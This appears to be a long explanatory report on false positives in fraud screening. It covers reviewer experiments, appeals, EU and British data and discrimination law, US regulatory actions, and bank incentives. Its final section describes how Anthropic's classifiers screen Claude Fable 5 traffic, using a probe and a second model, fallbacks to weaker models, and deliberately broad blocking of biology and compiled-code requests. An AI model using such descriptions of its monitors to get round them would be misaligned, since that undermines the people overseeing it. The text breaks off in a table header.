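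The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A benefit office could create the same problem if its staff can confirm a flag with one click but have to write a paragraph to dismiss it.

However, laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own jobs. Several of the other studies used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly.

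### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

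The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, one saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. They told the two AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased, generic one. Neither had much influence. Even when the grades clearly differed, participants chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this small influence changed who lost out. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

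The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports that conclusion, although participants did not follow the AI blindly. Those who had the AI overruled it so often that they earned no more than those without it, although most would have earned more by always following it. The 13 participants interviewed said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

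HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people imitated the AI much more. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with or without biased AI advice. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no strong reason to disagree with the AI. A reviewer who has only the record that triggered a flag is in a similar position.

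Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier Dutch work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

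The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. In contrast, Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system in *‘Just like I thought’* followed its advice when it matched their professional intuition. Explaining the advice had no effect on their trust in it. Such officers might correct a faulty system, but they might also reject a fair one that contradicts their prejudices.

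### Fraud analysts with and without a score

The most direct evidence on fraud screening comes from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They gave three professional analysts past payments from a large online merchant. The merchant's model had approved the safest payments and refused the riskiest, so the analysts saw the uncertain ones, about 15% of which were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a payment, refuse it or pass it to a senior colleague.

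The analysts first worked without the model's score, then with it, and finally with both the score and an explanation of which features had raised or lowered it. They reviewed 500 payments under each condition. The table applies the resulting rates to 1,000 payments, 150 of them fraudulent. The last column gives the range across three explanation methods.

| | No score | Score | Score and explanation |
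|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments refused | 159 | 102 | 68–103 |
| Frauds refused | 73 | 74 | 58–61 |
| Refusals that were correct | 31% | 42% | 37–43% |
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds | 58–67 seconds |

If the merchant had refused all 1,000 payments, it would have turned away 850 honest customers. Human review greatly reduced the number of false positives, because the analysts cleared most of those customers. But the analysts also approved about half the frauds, and most of the payments they refused were legitimate.

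When the analysts could see the score, they refused about a third fewer honest payments and caught no fewer frauds. The merchant's estimated losses hardly changed, because the researchers, after consulting the analysts, assumed that missing a fraud cost nearly four times as much as refusing an honest payment of the same value. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the analysts always worked without the score first.

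Explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions. With the most popular method, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. They did about as well with deliberately useless explanations, which pointed to details like the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Half the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, and the analysts could not pass difficult ones to a colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that such design choices can explain the different results. Both experiments had only three analysts, too few to show how reviewers in general would behave.

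### What reviewers need

The value of independent information to reviewers has the best support from field trials. American child protection workers decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate, and an unnecessary investigation places a heavy burden on a family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomly varied whether teams could see a risk score for 4,681 reports. The score came from the family's past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just said.

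When the teams had the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, because they could combine it with facts the model did not have. HMRC's reviewers had no such extra facts after managers removed the payroll check.

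In another trial, covering 4,752 children's cases, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) found that showing supervisors a risk score directed more help to the children at highest risk and reduced later reports of abuse. They found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Neither trial measured fraud decisions, where reviewers may have less to add to the computer's records.

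Workers with their own information may also pay little attention to the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers dismissed scores they disagreed with by saying that the model relied too much on the past and did not account for the context.

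Reviewers also need authority to overrule the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child abuse hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. An approval rule therefore need not stop people from correcting mistakes. The study did not compare workers with different powers, so we can't tell from it how many more mistakes they would correct without the rule.

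*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous, so giving reviewers more time may not reduce their mistakes. The fraud analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than without it, which suggests that quick decisions are not always careless. Reviewers can use extra time well only if they have more information to examine.

Experimenters have tested hiding the advice until reviewers have made their own judgement. In two experiments with mock criminal cases, wrong advice did more damage when participants saw it first. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on computer security alerts, warns that delaying advice can make experienced analysts rely on it too little. Hiding the score altogether, as DWP does, also removes any benefit reviewers might get from it, as the fraud analysts did.

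Reviewers who know that the system flagged every case in their queue also know that each claim is under suspicion, even if its score is hidden. Mixing in random cases, as DWP also does, may help, but none of these experiments tested it. An agency could test it by giving some reviewers only flagged cases and others a mixture, then comparing how often each group refused the same honest claims.

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, recommends that anti-fraud agencies study how examiners use scores as well as whether the scores are accurate. Experience alone may not teach examiners to disregard bad scores. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

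### Who complains, and how often they succeed

People who get past a reviewer's mistake have to appeal, and they can do that only if they know about the decision. In Britain, a bank or lender that suspects fraud can record a warning, called a marker, with Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation whose members check one another's warnings. The person may learn of it much later:

- Mr K applied for a John Lewis credit card in 2016 and discovered the marker in 2019, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-1692776*.
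- Miss P found two markers after having trouble opening accounts elsewhere. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5984856*, an investigator sided with HSBC because she had left a previous address off her application.
- Ms H learned of hers when her employer began disciplinary proceedings. The retailer Freemans rejected her complaint, but the investigator in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003511* thought she was more likely to be in financial difficulty than to have intended fraud.

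Cifas' *Complaints Form* requires people to complain to the company that recorded the marker and get its final response before Cifas can review the case. British companies normally have up to eight weeks to give that response. A customer can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial companies for free. The wait can be expensive even for people who win, as it was for the Bank of America customers who waited 57 to 164 days for their final refunds.

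The Financial Ombudsman Service says it hears from thousands of people who are unhappy about Cifas markers. *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*, by Gherson, a law firm that handles such disputes, reports that companies recorded more than 206,000 cases of misused accounts and other facilities in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. These figures don't show how many markers were wrong.

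*Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, up from 2,683 a year earlier. Of these, 705 were "restricted" cases, which involve suspected financial crime or customers with political connections. Parliament's Treasury Committee reports that the ombudsman upheld 36% of closure complaints, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three years. That figure covers closures in general, so the rate for people whom banks suspected of crime may be higher or lower.

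### Why few complaints do not mean few mistakes

Businesses made 666 of the complaints in 2023/24. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* reports that major banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts. If the two figures cover roughly the same period and the ombudsman upheld 36% of the business complaints, it found about 240 of those closures unfair.

If every business with a good case complained and won, only 0.2% of the closures were unfair. If one in 50 of those businesses did, the figure was nearly 9%, and if one in 100 did, it was 17%. The complaint count is the same in all three cases, so independent checks on a random sample of closures would give a much better estimate.

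The total can also change because different people are complaining. Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS publishes quarterly complaints data* (2026) reports 47,300 new complaints about all financial products in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier. Meanwhile, the ombudsman had begun charging claims companies and other professional representatives to bring cases. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, representatives of all kinds, including relatives, brought 45% of cases in spring 2025 but only 10% a year later. Complaints may therefore fall because fewer people have help, rather than because companies make fewer mistakes.

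The success rate of appeals is an unreliable measure of how often the original decisions were wrong, because it also depends on who appeals and how the appeal body decides. Claimants won most appeals against fraud findings in Michigan, while campaigners say that almost all appeals over South Africa's relief grant fail. A low success rate can mean that the original decisions were good, that honest people could not get the evidence they needed, or that the appeal body relied on the same faulty database as the original decision.

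### Reasons and tipping off

To appeal effectively, people need to know why they were flagged. Banks have two main arguments for not telling them. First, a customer who learns that the bank has reported her to the authorities could move the money, destroy records or warn accomplices. Revealing such a report is known as tipping off and can be a crime. Second, fraudsters who learn what triggered a flag can avoid doing it again. A gang can learn more from these explanations than an honest customer usually can, because it can open dozens of accounts and compare the explanations it gets.

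Critics reply that an honest customer cannot answer an accusation she has not heard. Mr K complained about his marker and about John Lewis's refusal to disclose certain information to him. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a weak reason or a careless decision. Freezing an account already warns a criminal that something is wrong, so withholding the explanation may hurt the innocent customer more than the guilty one. Suspicion can also reduce the warning a customer gets, because banks generally had to give two months' notice before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected fraud (Edgar, *Banks Under Scrutiny as Complaints Surge Over “De-Banking”*).

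The case for secrecy is strongest while an investigation is under way and the money could still disappear. It is weaker once the authorities have finished, and it does not justify keeping every flag secret, since many never lead to a report. The second argument applies mainly to the method of detection. A bank can tell Miss P that she left out an address without revealing how much that added to her score or which other combinations would have triggered a flag.

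Sometimes it is hard for a bank to tell a customer which fact made it suspicious without revealing how it detects fraud. If a bank tells a fraudster that it has linked his phone to an earlier fraud, he will buy another phone. An ombudsman from outside the bank can check such evidence in confidence, but may not know what is missing. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, Santander had recorded a marker because Mr G's name and other details matched earlier fraudulent applications, and the ombudsman said that evidence for a marker must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". A match like that could mean that the applicant is a fraudster, or that a fraudster once stole his identity. An applicant who has lost his passport can suggest the second explanation only if he knows about the match.

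## What do laws and regulators require?

Whether Mr G can learn about such a match depends partly on the law. Some laws set standards for the screening system, and others entitle the person it flags to an explanation, equal treatment or a proper investigation. Laws also punish banks and agencies for missing crime, which pushes them to flag more people.

### The AI Act's exemption for fraud detection

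The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage the systems' risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

Recital 58, in the Act's introduction, explains why credit scoring is on the list. A score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and it can repeat old patterns of discrimination. The recital exempts fraud detection that EU law provides for, without explaining why the same concerns do not apply.

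Banks have legal duties to look for fraud, criminals change their methods quickly, and a leaked description of a model would help them. These are reasons to keep documents confidential and let banks update their fraud models quickly, but they don't justify exempting the models from tests for bias. An applicant whom a lender mistakes for a fraudster loses the loan, just as one with a poor score does, and may find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

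Removing the exemption would not bring a model that scores card payments under point 5(b), because such a model does not assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so the EU would have to add a new entry to cover it.

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
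| Credit score for a person | High-risk |
| Fraud check on a loan application | Exempt if detecting fraud is its main purpose |
| Fraud check on a card payment | Not on the list |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life or health insurance | High-risk, with no fraud exemption |
| Evaluation of eligibility for essential benefits | High-risk |
| Risk assessment of people entering the EU | High-risk |

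Under the draft guidelines, the exemption is narrow. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose, and it does not cover money-laundering checks. Those checks usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, for the same reason as card payments. The insurance entry has no such exemption, as the law firm William Fry notes in *High-risk AI in financial services*.

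A lender also cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on what the system is for. If several components together materially influence a decision, the European Commission would treat them as one system. A lender that merged its fraud and credit scores into one number would therefore probably have a high-risk system. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

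Another gap in the Act is that it covers only AI. Recital 12 excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, Bank of America's three indicators or the Dutch student grant score.

### Benefit and border systems, and the new dates

Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It has no exemption for fraud. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check is harder to classify, because it selected applicants for investigation but did not grant or refuse welfare. An authority might argue that such a model does not evaluate eligibility. If the model does evaluate eligibility, the authority could not rely on the Act's exception for preparatory tasks, which excludes systems that profile people.

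The high-risk list includes border systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. The EU's planned travel authorisation is meant to screen for the same risks, but its screening rules will count as high-risk only if the software applying them is AI. Recital 59 excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category. A European model that selected tax returns for audit would therefore usually not be high-risk, even if it produced a racial gap like the one researchers found in America.

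None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A developer that lawfully puts a model on the market before that date can keep supplying it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. A lender could therefore adopt a new scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years under the old rules. The 2024 text sets separate deadlines of August 2030 for existing public-sector systems and the end of 2030 for AI in the EU's large border databases.

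The amendments also help auditors by allowing companies, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. A bank could use such data to test a card fraud model, but it must show that the data are strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete them afterwards. Cuatrecasas notes that the new article does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so a bank can choose not to collect the data.

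### Decisions without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to simple rules as well as AI, and it has no general exemption for fraud screening. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion (Recital 71). Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

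The word "solely" makes the rule easier to evade, because one company can calculate a score and another can act on it. The Court of Justice of the EU closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant would get no explanation from either company, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

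The judgment concerned creditworthiness, but the same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a vendor sells to banks if the banks follow the score almost automatically and the result is serious. A frozen wage account is probably serious enough, but one declined dinner payment probably is not.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could describe how far the result would have changed with different data.

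A lender might, for example, explain a refusal without revealing its whole model by telling a fruit picker that it would have approved her if her account had shown wages in two more months of the year. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Governments can still restrict access to protect criminal investigations, so the ruling does not end the secrecy around money-laundering reports.

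In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

#### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions automatically without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

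These safeguards mostly help after the decision, when a family may already be short of money. They also apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and HMRC's suspensions of child benefit show how minimal that involvement can be. The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision relied on profiling, but it does not specify what a reviewer must know or do, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether clicking "confirm" is enough.

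### Discrimination that nobody intended

Under European law, treating someone worse because of their ethnicity is direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A rule based on a feature correlated with ethnicity can therefore be unlawful even if it catches some fraud.

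The Court of Justice applied this to suspected fraud in a 2015 case from Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ normally installed meters about 1.7 metres up. In a mainly Roma district it put them six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, saying that people there tampered with meters. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to check whether the company could have protected its meters in a less harmful way and whether the burden on everyone in the district was disproportionate. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to rely on discrimination law, because the policy affected her too.

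Legal protection from discrimination depends on the characteristic. The EU's race equality directive covers services and social protection but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. Outside employment, no EU directive gives the same protection for religion, age or disability, although many national laws do. British public bodies have a duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police could not rely on a lack of evidence of bias, because they had not looked for any.

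#### The American dispute over disparate impact

American lawyers call the harm done by neutral rules disparate impact. A claimant usually has to show that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The company can reply that it has a legitimate business need, and the claimant can then propose a less discriminatory way to meet it. In the travel example, the claimant could propose checking for bookings instead of flagging every foreign payment.

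For decades, federal rules recognised disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination by lenders. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to move away from the doctrine. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B, which implements the Act, and by spring 2026 the bureau had stopped using it in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the proposal. The bureau made few changes to the proposal, and the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

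Two fair housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, have sued to overturn the revised ECOA rule. The companies offer services that help lenders find bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs argue that the statute allows disparate impact claims, while the CFPB argues that it bans only intentional discrimination. The bureau has a serious argument, because the Act lacks the phrases about effects that courts have relied on in other civil rights laws.

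The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and lenders must follow the revised rule in the meantime.

The change matters most for unintended errors. Credit scores are less accurate for people with thin files, and a lender can use them without intending harm. Under the revised rule, the resulting gap would not by itself violate federal credit law. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The Supreme Court recognised them in housing in 2015, so an agency cannot abolish them there by rewriting its regulations. The surviving claim against State Farm relies on the Fair Housing Act.

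#### Earnest and the college default rate

States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to approve and price loans. The state Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, had not tested them for disparate impact, and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations.

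One of its features was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. If two nurses earned the same salary and had never missed a payment, this would count against the one whose college had more former students who defaulted. The figure may help a lender predict default, but the state alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate "Knockout Rule" automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

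Earnest agreed to stop using both, to adopt written policies for its AI and to report regularly to the state. The settlement was an assurance filed in place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), so no judge ruled on the allegations. The settlement still gives other Massachusetts lenders a good reason to keep testing for disparate impact after the federal change.

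### Payment errors and unfair practices

American consumer law protects people who report a theft better than people whose honest payments a bank refuses. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, a bank that receives a report of an unauthorised electronic payment must investigate in good faith, review its own records and have a reasonable basis for rejecting the report. It has ten business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it first credits the customer with the disputed amount. It can take 90 days for some card purchases and foreign payments, but not for cash machine withdrawals.

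Those deadlines do not apply when a bank declines a purchase or freezes an account on its own suspicion. Customers must then rely on broader bans on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test suits false positives because it compares harm with benefit, and an excessive response can fail it even when the flag was correct. In *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, the CFPB used the test against the bank for freezing several accounts at once "when lesser restraints were available".

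Three of the orders against the banks have ended. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that its order had ended, and the CFPB released U.S. Bank from its order that September. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported that the OCC, which regulates national banks, ended its Bank of America order in June 2026. The CFPB's separate order bars Bank of America from rejecting reports or freezing unemployment benefit cards solely because of an automated filter. That order appears to remain in force, because it was due to last until at least July 2027 and the CFPB's summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, mentioned no termination as of June 2026.

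The OCC ends an order when a bank has complied, but also when the agency considers the remaining terms outdated or moves them into a new order, according to an OCC (2026) notice. Ending an order removes a specific instruction to the bank and the reporting that came with it. The underlying law, including the rules on unfairness, still applies but has to be enforced.

Britain has strengthened its rules so that payment firms generally have to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, if the contract was made since 28 April 2026. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime, so the customers most likely to be false positives may get neither notice nor explanation.

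#### What Rite Aid had to test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the same idea of unfairness to the security system of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of American shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search her, order her to leave or call the police. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

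The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid alleged thousands of false matches, with more of them in areas where many residents were Black or Asian. An FTC commissioner said one stored photograph produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. No one could have visited all those shops in that time, so comparing the times and places of the alerts would have exposed the fault. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stored poor-quality images and did not test the system's accuracy or track how often it was wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order.

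The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. Before using any other automated biometric system to monitor customers, the company had to test it under realistic conditions, then retest it at least once a year. The tests had to examine whether errors varied with race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid also had to tell customers when it acted against them because of a match, investigate their complaints and stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

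Few other legal documents set out duties to test for false positives in as much detail as the FTC's order against Rite Aid. But the order bound only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025. For other companies, it is a guide to what the FTC considered reasonable in 2023, and a later commission may ask for less.

### Why missing a crime usually costs more

Banks face much larger penalties for missing money laundering than for closing an honest customer's account. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion after criminals laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through it. That is more than 13 times the $225 million in fines that Bank of America paid over its fraud filter, although Bank of America also had to compensate customers.

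TD Bank had left most of its transactions unmonitored, so its case does not mean that a bank will pay billions for misjudging one restaurant. But regulators also punish smaller failures. In May 2026 the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank over weaknesses in its money laundering controls (OCC, 2026). American law protects banks from lawsuits for reporting a customer as suspicious, but does not protect them if they fail to report someone they should have. So a compliance officer who is unsure will usually find it safer to file the report.

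Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse people up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a bank transfer. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half.

Suppose a customer wants to send £5,000 to a builder she has never paid before. If he is a fraudster, letting the transfer through will cost her bank £2,500. If he is honest, stopping it may cost the bank £10 in staff time. Under the cost formula for a flag, the bank saves money by stopping the transfer when the probability of fraud is above 10 / (10 + 2,500), or about 0.4%. This means stopping it saves money even when the builder is 99.5% likely to be honest.

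The customer may lose much more than £10 if the builder takes another job. If the delay costs her £100, and the calculation includes the whole £5,000 that a fraud would take, the threshold rises to 110 / (110 + 5,000), or about 2.2%. The bank's own threshold is less than a fifth of this. Before the reimbursement rule, the bank had the opposite incentive, because it often lost nothing when a fraudster tricked its customer. The rule raised the bank's losses from missed fraud but not from wrongly stopped payments.

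Under another British rule, also from October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can delay a transfer to investigate, but for no more than 72 hours longer than usual. It must normally tell the customer and cover any interest or charges the delay causes. It does not have to cover other losses, such as losing a builder because the payment was late.

American banks usually have to refund payments that a thief made, but not those that a scammer persuaded the customer to make. They therefore have less reason than British banks to stop a suspicious transfer, which spares some honest customers a delay but leaves some victims without their money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued three large banks in December 2024 over fraud on the payment network Zelle, then dropped the case in March 2025, according to the advocacy group Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Pending Enforcement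 Actions Memo* (2025).

#### Britain's new powers over benefit claimants' accounts

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to check the accounts of people who have done nothing suspicious. The banks look for signs that someone receiving Universal Credit or certain other benefits may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. They must send DWP details of the matching accounts, and DWP can fine banks that do not comply.

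A claimant may have £20,000 in her account because she is hiding savings, or because she is looking after her late mother's money until her brothers receive their shares. The bank can see the balance but not who is entitled to it. The government has said that a match will not prove fraud and that a person will make any decision about benefits. The Act also provides for an independent review of how DWP uses the power. These safeguards will work only if staff ask about the money before they stop a payment.

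Governments could also make agencies pay for their mistakes. Suppose HMRC had owed £10 for each day that it wrongly withheld child benefit. If the 14,400 eligible families had waited four weeks on average, the bill would have been about £4 million. HMRC would have spent less than half that by waiting a month for replies before suspending anyone.

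## Do the safety filters on AI models have the same problem?

AI companies also screen for rare wrongdoing. A few of their users may want help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, while many scientists, doctors and programmers ask about the same subjects for honest reasons. The companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this on purpose and expected many false positives.

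A year earlier, Anthropic had been more selective. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was blocking more because it worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

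### How a request becomes an answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards of the later version Fable 5.1, describes the filter for computer security. A probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to computer security. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the request. Banks often give their second check to a specialist who can telephone the customer, rather than to another model.

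Engineers train the biology classifier on examples they create from written rules about what to allow and what to block. It therefore learns what the company has chosen to block, whereas a fraud model learns from past payments that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent.

When the system flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. By August 2026, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 for computer security and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback happened. Fable can also run in a mode that blocks flagged requests without a substitute answer.

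A safety filter may flag a request because of text the user didn't write. Sebastian van de Meer, a German IT security blogger, explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the classifiers on two related models check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A nurse who asks for a summary of a long web page could trigger a flag because of a paragraph she hasn't read.

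### Vaccines, snake venom and software flaws

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Someone planning to spread the disease would have to grow it too. Anthropic gives this example along with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Questions about growing a virus or purifying a toxin are therefore entangled features, meaning that they can come from both legitimate researchers and people planning harm.

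Programmers who want to fix a security flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic tries to tell them apart by what they are examining. Defenders usually have a program's source code, the text that programmers write, while attackers often have only the compiled version that runs on a computer. Since September 2026, Fable has allowed users to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs.

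The distinction between source code and compiled programs helps many defenders, but it does not cleanly separate harmless work from attacks. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business without leaving the source code, so only the compiled program can be examined. Anthropic acknowledges that people can have harmless reasons for examining compiled programs, but blocks the practice because attackers use it more.

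### What the published percentages count

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a share of all sessions, including those of people who never mention biology or computer security. It also counts triggers on dangerous requests as well as harmless ones, so it is neither a false positive rate nor a hit rate.

It also reveals little about any one profession. The numbers below are an invented example of 100,000 sessions.

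| Users | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
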